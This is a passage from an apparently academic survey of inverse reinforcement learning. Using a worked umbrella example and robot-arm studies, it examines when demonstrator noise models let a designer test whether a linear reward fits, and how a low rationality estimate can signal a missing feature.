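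Van der Laan and colleagues use log π(a | s) as the reward, which fits any behaviour. It generally differs from the true reward, but only by c(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′). The expected discounted sum of these terms along a path is c(s₀), the value of c at the starting state, which no policy can change. The difference in value between any two policies is therefore the same under log π as under the true reward, as long as the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the choice model are right. Van der Laan and colleagues then show how to estimate such quantities with machine learning and correct the resulting bias, so that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

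For A, we can calculate by hand how much more it is worth to carry the umbrella only in rain than to carry it every day. The two policies differ only on dry days, when log π is ln 0.8 for leaving the umbrella and ln 0.2 for carrying it, a gap of 1.39. If half of all days are dry, carrying it only in rain is worth 0.69 more per day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.94. The fitted linear reward has an umbrella weight of 0, so it gives a difference of 0.

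The unit is the scale of A's errors. When one option is worth one unit more than the other, A picks it 73 per cent of the time. If A's choices were less reliable on dry days than in rain, the unit would differ between the two, and the interval would no longer measure a difference in preference.

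## Which assumptions about noise make the explanations distinguishable

C carried the umbrella on 90 of 100 rainy days and 50 of 100 dry ones. The best that a linear reward with a constant β can do is to predict the pooled rate of 0.7 in all weathers, which the likelihood-ratio test rejected with a statistic of 40.7. The linear reward and the constant β therefore can't both be right. Two accounts of C fit the record perfectly, and each gives up one of them:

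- Indifference: C's reward is 2.20 × rain × umbrella, and β is 1 every day. C doesn't care about umbrellas when it is dry.
- Inattention: C's reward is 2.20 × umbrella, and β is 1 in rain and 0 on dry days. C always likes the umbrella, but doesn't think about it when it is dry.

Under both accounts, β times the value gap is 2.20 in rain and 0 on dry days. They therefore assign the same probability to every possible record of weather and umbrellas, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many days are observed.

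A carrying rate determines only the product of β and the gap. On C's dry days the product is 0, so either β or the gap is 0. If β is 0, the gap could be anything, and C might even hate carrying an umbrella on those days.

### What each assumption lets a test reject

The table lists assumptions about demonstrator noise from weakest to strongest. The second column gives the carrying rates that some linear reward could produce under each assumption.

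| Assumption | Rates in rain and on dry days | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The better option wins at least half the time | Both at least 50%, or both at most 50% | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Boltzmann, with β varying up to fourfold | On the same side of 50%, with log-odds up to fourfold apart | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
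| Boltzmann, with one β | Equal | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |

If we don't restrict errors, we can pick any linear reward, such as one that values the umbrella at 1, and declare that A errs on 20 per cent of rainy days and 80 per cent of dry ones. We can do the same for any record, so no record can fail the test.

Suppose that people choose the better of two options at least half the time, and choose equally good options equally often. If w₂ is positive, carrying is better in all weathers, so both carrying rates must be at least 50 per cent. If w₂ is negative, both must be at most 50 per cent. A's rates of 80 and 20 per cent fit neither case. With a positive w₂, the probability that A would leave the umbrella at home on 80 of 100 dry days is at most 6 in 10 billion. With a negative w₂, the same bound applies to the 80 rainy days on which A carried it. C's rates fit a positive w₂.

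For two options, this assumption amounts to a Boltzmann demonstrator whose β can take any value from 0 upwards in each state. If the demonstrator chooses the better option with probability p, then β = ln(p/(1 − p))/gap reproduces that rate. If β could also be negative, A would pass with w₂ = 1.39 and a β of 1 in rain and −1 on dry days. This would describe a person who likes umbrellas but tends to do the opposite of what they want on dry days. We can therefore reject a linear reward for A only if we assume that A is not such a person.

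C passes only narrowly. If C's true dry-day rate were 45 per cent, a long enough record would lead to a rejection. If it were 55 per cent, a linear reward with a β of about 0.09 on dry days would explain it. A record of 100 dry days can't distinguish these cases reliably, since the count has a standard deviation of 5 days.

A designer may be willing to say how much β can vary. If it can vary fourfold, C still fails the test, with a statistic of 6.4 for the best linear reward, but if it can vary tenfold, the statistic drops to 1.2 and C passes. So the designer can reject a linear reward for C without assuming that β is constant, but must assume some limit on how much less attentive C is on dry days.

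If the reward is linear, inattention can explain C's choices only if C's attention, and so β, varies with the weather. For any given β, a linear reward makes the carrying rate the same in rain and on dry days. The same is true of any mixture of βs, provided the mixture doesn't change with the weather. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) describes a model in which each trajectory has its own combination of a reward and a temperature (the inverse of β). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes a standard baseline in which all demonstrators share a reward but β can differ between them. In that baseline, the designer fixes the βs before fitting the reward and assigns the same β to demonstrators with the same declared level of suboptimality.

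Assuming one β leads to the most rejections, but if C is really inattentive, the rejection is a false alarm. The assumption can also make the test miss an unrepresentable preference. Suppose someone values the umbrella at 4.4 in rain and 2.2 on dry days, but rushes on wet mornings, so that β is 0.5 in rain and 1 otherwise. They carry it on 90 per cent of days, wet or dry, so their record looks just like B's.

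### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy if the planner, given that reward, produces that policy.

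Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy under some planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. This works for every reward, including every linear one, so no behaviour can refute the linear class unless we restrict the planner. More observations don't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

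Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a 2017 result by Everitt and others on how much loss this ignorance can cause. For any policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose a helper packs C's bag on dry days without knowing whether the umbrella is worth 1 or −1 to C. Always packing it or never packing it could each lose 1 a day compared with the right choice. Deciding by coin flip loses 0.5 a day on average in either case, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

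A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They then construct three absurd explanations that are compatible with any policy. For A's majority policy, these are:

- A wants nothing, and simply has the habit of carrying an umbrella in rain and leaving it at home on dry days.
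- A gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what A does in each kind of weather, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- A gets −1 for doing exactly what A does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of this policy can be. Any compatible planner and reward produce the policy in one short step, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest explanation. Building any of the three from the policy takes only a few more lines of code. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its opposite.

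These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human is far more complex than the absurd ones. They argue, for example, that a full account would have to specify why anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. So the paper proves that simplicity doesn't exclude bad explanations, but not that it favours them over good ones.

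C's record is a small example of the same difficulty. Its log-odds are 2.20 × rain, which we can read as an umbrella weight of 2.20 × rain with β = 1, or as a weight of 2.20 with β = rain. Each reading has one fitted number and one multiplication by rain, so a penalty on the number of parameters doesn't separate them, and a penalty on program length could hardly do so either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. Because people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people share such assumptions. The rule that β is never negative would be a modest example.

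### Learning the planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for weaker assumptions than a fixed error model. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. With a model that allows only random errors, we can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish early, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

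They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who maximises a reward in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. So they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the designer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

To compare these approaches, Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One planned optimally, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were versions of these with Boltzmann errors. They used a neural network as the planner. They scored each approach by the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

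| Planner used for the inference | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 79.7 |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learned together with the reward, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Learned together with the reward, with no such start | 2.6 |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. With nothing pulling the planner towards optimality, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, yet the method predicted behaviour well. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 62.0 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. So good predictions are not evidence that a method has correctly separated the reward from the errors.

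Learning the planner introduces error, because a neural network plans only approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1 and the one learned from known rewards scored 86.9. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning, but their averages look more favourable to learning. The exact planner averaged only 71.9 over all 12 demonstrators, because it assumed optimal behaviour and scored below 10 on two of the noisy ones. The rewards in this study could take any value in any state, so it compares ways of handling errors but does not test whether a reward linear in given features fits the demonstrations.

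In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. They report near-perfect results on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, and prove that with enough data the method reaches the best possible average accuracy. The people it is used on must make the same kinds of errors as appear in the training data.

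A network can have the best possible average accuracy and still be wrong about C. Suppose half of the people with records like C's value the umbrella at 2.20 on dry days and the other half value it at 0. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict 1.10, which is wrong for all of them. Known rewards help more if they come from C's own dry mornings.

### What a wrong error model does to the fitted reward

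Another approach is to accept that the error model will be wrong and ask how much harm this does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a learner with unlimited data and an assumed model that can reproduce the observed policy exactly. They prove the following:

- A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors infers a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Under any other rule, it may not.
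- The same learner is sure to rank all policies correctly only if the demonstrator really is Boltzmann. The learner may have the wrong β, but the true β must be the same in every state.
- A learner that assumes error-free choices has no such protection against any departure from its model.

The first result assumes that the better option wins more than half the time, rather than at least half. An exact rate of 50 per cent then means both options are equally good, so C would have to be indifferent on dry days. But no record is enough to distinguish 50 per cent from 50.1 per cent, and at 50.1 per cent C could again be slightly attentive and have a linear reward.

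A fitted reward can imply the right optimal policies and still give the wrong answer about linearity. Suppose C is a nearly inattentive umbrella lover who carries the umbrella on 55 per cent of dry days. If we fit a separate umbrella weight for each kind of weather and assume β = 1, the dry-day weight is 0.20, while the true weight is 2.20. The fitted reward correctly implies that C should always carry the umbrella. But linearity requires the same weight in all weathers, and the fitted weights wrongly suggest that the weight varies.

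When choices are sequential, a maximum-entropy demonstrator doesn't always choose the best action most often. In the last section's example, two of the three routes begin on a shared road. If the third route is better by 0.5, it gets a weight of exp(0.5), or 1.65, while the shared road gets a weight of 2 for its two routes. The driver therefore takes the shared road 55 per cent of the time. A feasibility test based on majority choices would infer the wrong preference and could reject a correct linear reward.

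Skalse and Abate show that their results hold almost unchanged when rewards must be linear in given features. But these results apply only if the assumed model can reproduce the data, and a test rejects the linear class precisely when the model can't. The results therefore help to interpret a pass but not a rejection.

Assuming the wrong constant β is the only harmless mistake in these results. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in an appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for linear rewards, a maximum-entropy policy depends only on the product of β and the weights. If B's true weight is 1.10 and β is 2, a designer who assumes β = 1 will find a weight of 2.20, and both the predictions and the test statistic will be the same as with the right β.

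This holds only if the weights can be arbitrarily large, but Villin and colleagues limit their length. If a designer assumed β = 1 and allowed no weight above 1, the best prediction for B would be a carrying rate of 73 per cent. The statistic against the saturated model would be 35.3, so the test would reject B's linear reward only because of the limit.

The scale matters when someone later uses the reward. Villin and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a term that grows with the square of the relative error in β, and more demonstrations don't remove that term. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests learning the temperature along with the reward or calibrating it on validation data. In the umbrella example, validation choices of the same kind as the demonstrations wouldn't help, because every β predicts them equally well once the weight is adjusted to match.

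### Options the demonstrator overlooked

So far we have assumed that the person considers both options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

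A linear reward and a constant β can produce C's record if C sometimes overlooks the umbrella. Suppose the umbrella is worth 2.20 in all weathers and β is always 1, but on four of every nine dry mornings the umbrella is in a cupboard and C doesn't think of it. C then carries it on 5/9 × 90 = 50 per cent of dry days.

A linear reward can also produce A's record if A sometimes overlooks the umbrella. If the umbrella is worth 1.39 and A overlooks it on three of every four dry mornings, A carries it on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. This undermines the rejection of a linear reward for A, which assumed that A chooses the better option at least half the time. Random choice moves a rate towards 50 per cent, but overlooking an option makes the person's default more frequent, which here is leaving without an umbrella.

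Freedman and colleagues measured the loss from assuming the wrong set of options in simulations on grids with lava, where the true reward was linear in the features. The simulated person picked the best path from one set of options, and the robot assumed a different set. When the best path overall was in both sets, the average loss was between −0.04 and 0.04. When only the robot's set contained the best path, it was 0.228 if the robot's set also included all of the person's options, and 2.059 if some of the person's options were missing from the robot's set. In that last case, the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's set, and the robot may infer that the person likes lava. The median loss was 0 in every group.

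The umbrella in the cupboard can mislead in the same way. On those mornings C's only option is to leave without it, but the designer thinks C also considered taking it, which is the better option. Each of those mornings therefore counts as evidence that C dislikes umbrellas. Freedman and colleagues point out that a wrong set of options is easy to detect when someone does something the robot thought impossible. Overlooking can't be detected this way, because leaving without the umbrella is always among the options the designer expects.

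### Data that would separate the accounts

Indifference, inattention and overlooking could each explain C's behavior on dry days. We can't tell them apart by recording the same things on more days, but we can by making other observations on dry mornings.

| Observation on dry mornings | Indifference | Inattention | Overlooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C makes the umbrella choice twice, and the choices agree | 50% | 50% | 90% |
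| C faces a choice with a known right answer, and gets it right | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| C gets a payment worth 1 for carrying the umbrella, and carries it | 73% | 50% | 53% |

In the first row, both choices have to come from the same morning. C's record has 100 dry days, but the umbrella may be in the cupboard on some and by the door on others. If C overlooks the umbrella, C leaves it both times. If C sees it, the choices agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. The overall probability that they agree is 4/9 + 5/9 × 0.82, or 90 per cent.

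Repeated choices can also reveal a missing feature. If C follows a forecast that the designer can't see, and never errs, the two choices will always agree. The method's weakness is that C may remember the first choice and repeat it to be consistent.

The choice in the second row should have a right answer that is better by a known amount, here 2.20, and both options should be plainly visible. For example, C could choose between a larger and a smaller sum of money. Twenty mornings are enough to tell whether C chooses correctly 90 per cent or 50 per cent of the time. If we conclude that C is attentive when at least 15 of the 20 answers are right, we will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time if C is attentive and 2 per cent if C is choosing at random.

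This assumes that C is as attentive to the money as to the umbrella. Shah and colleagues call their similar assumption strong, since people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Asking C a question may also make C more attentive. Recording mistakes that C makes anyway, such as forgetting the house keys on dry mornings, would be less intrusive. Schwarzer and colleagues mention a driving study that estimated people's expertise this way by assuming that nobody wants to hit obstacles.

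Changing the stakes makes it possible to measure β and the preference separately. Let g be the value gap between carrying the umbrella and leaving it, and let m be the value of the payment. The log-odds of carrying the umbrella are

βg without the payment, and β(g + m) with it

The difference is βm. Dividing βg by βm cancels β and gives g/m, the value of the umbrella in units of the payment. The designer can calculate this value separately for rainy and dry days, and a linear reward requires the two to be equal. β can now differ between rainy and dry days, as long as it is the same with and without the payment in each.

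That may fail too, because the payment itself may make C more attentive. If it made an inattentive C fully attentive, C would carry the umbrella on 96 per cent of dry days, well above the 73 per cent expected under indifference. But if it raised β only from 0 to 0.31, the rate would also be 73 per cent. Doubling the payment would then help distinguish the two explanations. An indifferent C would carry the umbrella 88 per cent of the time, and a partly attentive C 79 per cent, if the larger payment didn't raise β further.

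If C's dry-day rate stays at 50 per cent whatever the payment, βm is 0 and the designer can't calculate g/m. C's dry-day choices would then contain no information about what C wants, and the record would give no reason to reject a linear reward.

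## Experiments in which the missing feature was known

We know what A, B, C and D want only because we invented them. Experimenters can come close to knowing what real people want by telling them what to care about. The experimenters then choose a feature list that includes or omits the feature that matters, and check whether a test gives the right answer.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) began this work by studying people who push a robot arm to correct its movement. The method estimates β and treats a low value as a sign that the robot's features can't explain what the person did. It builds on earlier work on predicting how pedestrians move. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) generalized the method and extended it to demonstrations,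 in which the person guides the arm through the whole task.

### Using β to measure confidence in the features

If the feature list is complete, some weights should make the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, and β will be high for those weights. If an important feature is missing, the behaviour should look almost random under any weights, and β will be low for all of them. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

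1. Consider only weight vectors w of length 1. This fixes the scale of β, since only the product βw affects the probabilities.
2. Make a grid of candidates and give each pair of w and β the same starting probability. With three features, the grid had 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.
3. For each demonstration τ, multiply the probability of every pair by P(τ | w, β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
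4. Raise a flag if, for every weight vector, the most probable β is below a threshold ε.

The likelihood is the maximum-entropy one with β put back in:

P(τ | w, β) = exp(βw · f(τ)) / Σ exp(βw · f(τ′))

The sum should cover every possible trajectory, which is impossible for a robot arm. Bobu and colleagues instead drew random weight vectors, used an optimiser to find good trajectories for them, and summed over the resulting 1,500. They say they cannot justify this choice theoretically but that it works well in practice.

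The choice matters because β measures how good a demonstration is compared with the sampled trajectories. Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to β shows that, for given weights, the best β makes the model's expected reward equal to the demonstration's reward. If the sampled trajectories' rewards under some weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a demonstration with a reward of 0.9 has a β of about 10, and one with a reward of 0.5 has a β of 0. If the sample also included many bad trajectories, spreading the rewards evenly from −9 to 1, the demonstration with a reward of 0.5 would have a β of about 2. A threshold on β therefore only makes sense for a particular sample of trajectories.

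The grid also contained no negative weights because the designers assumed, for example, that everyone wants the cup away from the laptop. Someone who wanted it near the laptop could be flagged even though their reward is linear in the features.

If the umbrella weight in the umbrella example is fixed at 1 or −1, β is 2.20 for B, 0.85 for C, and 0 for A and D, as in the likelihood fit. Someone who has B's preference but errs on 30 per cent of days also has a β of 0.85, so any threshold that flags C will also flag this person.

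### Twelve people carrying a cup

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot's three features were efficiency (based on speed), distance from the table, and closeness to the laptop. The instructions varied, so the researchers knew in each case whether the feature people were supposed to care about was one of the three.

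| Instruction | Feature in the list? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weights for 10 of 12 | β of about 1 on the right weights | Correct |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights | Low β for all weights | Correct |
| The same, from another starting position | No, but the laptop feature was correlated with it | High β on the laptop weight for some people, low β for others | Low β, slightly higher for the laptop weight | Missed detection |
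| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear peak | Fairly high β on the right weights | False alarm until pooled |

In the laptop case, one good demonstration gave a peak at a β of about 100, the top of the grid. Pooling all 12 lowered it to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. Two poor demonstrations can have a large effect. If rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten demonstrations with a reward of 0.99 each give a β of about 100, but adding two with a reward of 0.1 lowers the pooled β to about 6. The pooled demonstrations still supported the right weights more strongly than a single one did. But a designer who had set ε at 3 based on good single demonstrations would have flagged the pooled data, even though the list contained the right feature.

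When people kept the cup away from their bodies, β was low for every weight vector, and pooling made this clearer. The paper also tests a simulated trajectory that an optimiser computed for the same goal. This trajectory contains no mistakes, but its β is also low for every weight vector. A flawless demonstrator can therefore look like a random one if the list lacks the feature they care about.

The missed detection came from a change in the arm's starting position. From the new position, some people's routes around their own body also kept well clear of the laptop, and a high weight on the laptop feature explained these routes very well. Other people took the shortest route that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, which no listed feature could explain. Pooling both groups lowered β, though not to the same level for every weight vector. As with recording C only on rainy days, more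 demonstrations help only if they include situations where the two features vary separately.

*Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020), a short summary of this work, states that β was always low for all weights when the list lacked the relevant feature, regardless of the number of inputs. The correlated case is an exception. But the summary does name confusing a missing feature with noise as the method's greatest drawback, and it leaves open how much data is enough to avoid that confusion.

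The false alarm arose because the designers had defined the table feature as the sum of the cup's distances from the table at every point along the route. The best route under that definition drops straight to the table and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them but looked like a poor attempt at the task as the designers had defined it. Pooling helped because the 12 demonstrations together pointed to one weight vector, while each alone was compatible with several.

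We could also dispute whether this was a false alarm. Experimenters know what they told people to care about, but not everything that people actually cared about. If people lowered the cup gradually because they prefer smooth movements, and the efficiency feature only partly captures this preference, then their reward depended on something outside the list of features and the low confidence was right.

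### Corrections by hand

When someone pushes a moving arm, the robot has to react at once, and there is no time to update a whole grid of weights. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β without estimating the weights. They assume that a person first decides how the features should change and then looks for the easiest push that achieves this. Let u be the actual push, as a list of k joint torques, and u\* the smallest push that would have changed the robot's listed features by the same amount. λ is how much the person minds the effort. The log-likelihood is then, apart from a constant,

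−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β

Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

The difference in brackets is wasted effort. Suppose k = 2 and λ = 1, distance from the table is the only feature, and only downward force changes it. A push of 1 downwards and 0.1 sideways wastes 0.01, so β̂ is 100. A push of 0.1 downwards and 1 sideways wastes 1, so β̂ is 1. The second push makes little sense as an attempt to lower the cup, so the person was probably trying to do something else, such as turn the cup upright. But someone who wanted to lower the cup and pushed clumsily would also waste effort.

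The size of β̂ depends on λ, so the researchers had to find out which values count as low. They asked 12 more people each to correct one thing on purpose: the distance from the table, the distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot recorded the pushes without learning from them. The researchers then calculated β̂ for the same pushes under feature lists that included the corrected feature and lists that left it out.

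This design suits our question because the person and the push stay the same, so clumsiness cannot explain a difference in β̂ between two lists. β̂ was significantly higher when the list contained the feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017) and mostly close to 0 when it did not. β̂ also had a much wider range when the feature was included, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to some people being better than others at correcting the arm.

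The evidence that the means differ is stronger than the evidence that β̂ can classify single pushes. The F statistic implies that the content of the list accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in β̂ within this analysis. Because the values are so skewed, this figure may understate how well a threshold would separate the two groups, but the groups must still overlap, since one is concentrated near 0 and the other covers a wide range that starts near 0. The p-value may also be too small, because the 521 degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated hundreds of values from 12 people as independent observations.

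Bobu and colleagues fitted one chi-squared distribution to the β̂ values from lists with the feature and another to those from lists without it, rather than setting a threshold. The robot uses the two distributions to calculate the probability that its features explain a new push. It changes its weights less when this probability is low, and not at all when it is zero.

A third group of 12 people then tested this in four tasks. In two, the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the feature list contained the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the desired trajectory beforehand, then corrected a robot that estimated β and one that kept β fixed, without knowing how either worked. The main measure, regret, was the difference in features between the desired trajectory and the robot's.

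Estimating β significantly lowered regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it was present (p = 0.9991). The weights also fluctuated less with estimated β when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025), and participants reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046).

These results show that the robot does better when it learns little from pushes that its features can't explain, but not that it can tell whether a feature is missing or the person slipped. If a feature is missing, learning from the push would change the wrong weight, and if the person slipped, there is nothing to learn. A smaller update is sensible in both cases, so the robot can benefit from β̂ without telling them apart. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish missing features from a wrong Boltzmann model of the person.

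### Asking for a new feature when β is low

The distinction matters more when the robot responds to a low β by asking for a new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), if the estimated β for a push is below ε, the robot stops and asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person gives "feature traces", movements from a place where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they start above the laptop and move the arm away in several directions. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each trace. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of 0, then updates the weight using the original push.

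The experiments mainly tested whether this teaching works. In three tasks, an expert gave the robot two known features and taught it a third. The resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those a neural network learned directly from demonstrations, given the same known features. Twelve other people then each taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964).

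But the researchers told these people which features to teach. The study reused the earlier work's detection method and did not test how often a low β would lead someone to teach a feature they don't care about. Bobu and colleagues later extended feature traces to learning from demonstrations. In that version, the person teaches all the features one at a time before demonstrating the task, so the robot doesn't need to detect a missing one.

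A designer could check whether the missing feature caused the low β by recalculating β for the same push with the new feature included. The value should be much higher if the missing feature was the cause, and should stay low if the person merely pushed clumsily, unless the new feature happens to match the slip. The published algorithm updates the weights without this check, which would need no further input from the person.

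Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the same idea to robots that guess what a user is trying to do and help with it. When none of the known intentions explains the user's input, the robot gives back control, watches the user finish the task, and adds the new intention to its list. In a case study and a user study, this worked better than earlier methods when the intention was new, and still performed well when the intention was already known. As with small updates, handing back control does little harm if the user was just clumsy, but adding an intention learned from clumsy input could do more harm.

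### When attention differs between features

So far, a single β has described how closely a demonstration follows the whole reward. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁(τ) + … + βₖwₖfₖ(τ))

Someone carrying coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. The β for the laptop feature is then close to 0, and the demonstrations look the same as those of someone who doesn't care about the laptop. This is the same ambiguity between inattention and indifference as on C's dry days, except that attention now varies between features rather than with the weather.

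The change affects a test of the linear class differently, because the products β₁w₁, …, βₖwₖ are themselves the weights of a linear reward. If a person neglects the same features in every demonstration, a linear reward fits as well as before, but its weights on the neglected features are too small. The test correctly passes even though the fitted reward is wrong. If the person's attention moves from one feature to another between demonstrations, a single set of products may not fit every demonstration, and a test could reject a linear reward.

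Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. People who attend to the distance from the laptop should keep it fairly constant, so widely varying distances suggest that they neglected it. To learn how much variation counts as high, the researchers simulated demonstrators who optimised each possible subset of the features. High variation can also mean that the person doesn't care about a feature, so in some simulations they asked a language model, GPT-5.2, which features a typical person would consider necessary and dropped the rest. The model's answer supplies the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say inference needs.

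In the user study, 12 people physically guided a robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and people. The robot then asked for three more demonstrations in each of two tasks, one in which it was unsure about the distance from the laptop and one about the distance from people. Every participant experienced three kinds of request:

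- Unguided: the robot only asked for demonstrations.
- Rollout: the robot first showed how it would do the task.
- Explanation: the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set, fitted a reward, and measured the change in the true reward of the resulting behaviour, normalised by the range of possible rewards. The true reward rose by 0.021 after explanations, and fell by 0.018 after unguided requests and by 0.016 after rollouts. The differences between conditions were significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001).

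Most of this gain came from how the researchers fitted the reward. In the explanation condition, they gave the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low one in the initial set, and did the reverse for the other features. They did not do this in the other conditions, where they couldn't know what people had attended to. Without this weighting, the explanation condition also made things worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly (all p ≥ 0.183). Knowing what people had attended to improved the fitted reward, but the study provides little evidence that the explanations produced better demonstrations. The explanations also did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred them.

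The robot always named the right feature, so this study did not test detection on people. When the robot asked about the distance from people, the standard deviation of that distance across participants was 0.099, compared with 0.022 for unguided requests. The explanation had increased attention to the feature, but some participants demonstrated a reasonable working distance and others moved as far away as they could. If a designer pooled these demonstrations and took high variation as a sign of neglect, the feature that people were concentrating on could look neglected. The method may do better with demonstrations from one person, who presumably interprets the request the same way each time.

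A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-demonstrated features and starts afresh on the neglected ones, so its questions concentrate on those. In a study with 12 people, both this starting point (F(1,11) = 126.68) and naming the neglected feature (F(1,11) = 71.92) significantly improved the fitted reward after ten questions. The researchers again supplied the correct list of neglected features. In simulations where the robot had to find them itself, wrongly labelling a well-demonstrated feature as neglected made the reward worse until enough answers came in to correct it.

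### What the experimenters did not vary

In every detection test, the missing feature was a single quantity, such as the distance from the person's body. Nobody tested a missing combination of listed features, as in A's preference, or a preference that depends on history. For example, someone may want a full cup kept away from the laptop but not mind an empty one passing over it. A reward that is linear in fullness and distance can't express this preference, but β will still be high if nearly all their cups are full.

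The studies also report no error rates for a fixed threshold. If we count the two poor laptop demonstrations as false alarms, the rate is 2 in 12, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 per cent. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing ε using a few simulated trajectories. An optimiser produces much better trajectories than people do, so this seems likely to set ε too high. Demonstrations from real people with a complete feature list, like the labelled pushes in the corrections study, would be a better guide.

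The experiments also did not vary carelessness and the feature list together. Bobu and colleagues removed features without controlling how many errors people made, while Merker and colleagues directed people's attention but kept every relevant feature in the list. To find out how often a low β comes from carelessness and how often from a missing feature, researchers could ask people to do the task both with full attention and while counting backwards, then fit each set of demonstrations with and without the relevant feature.

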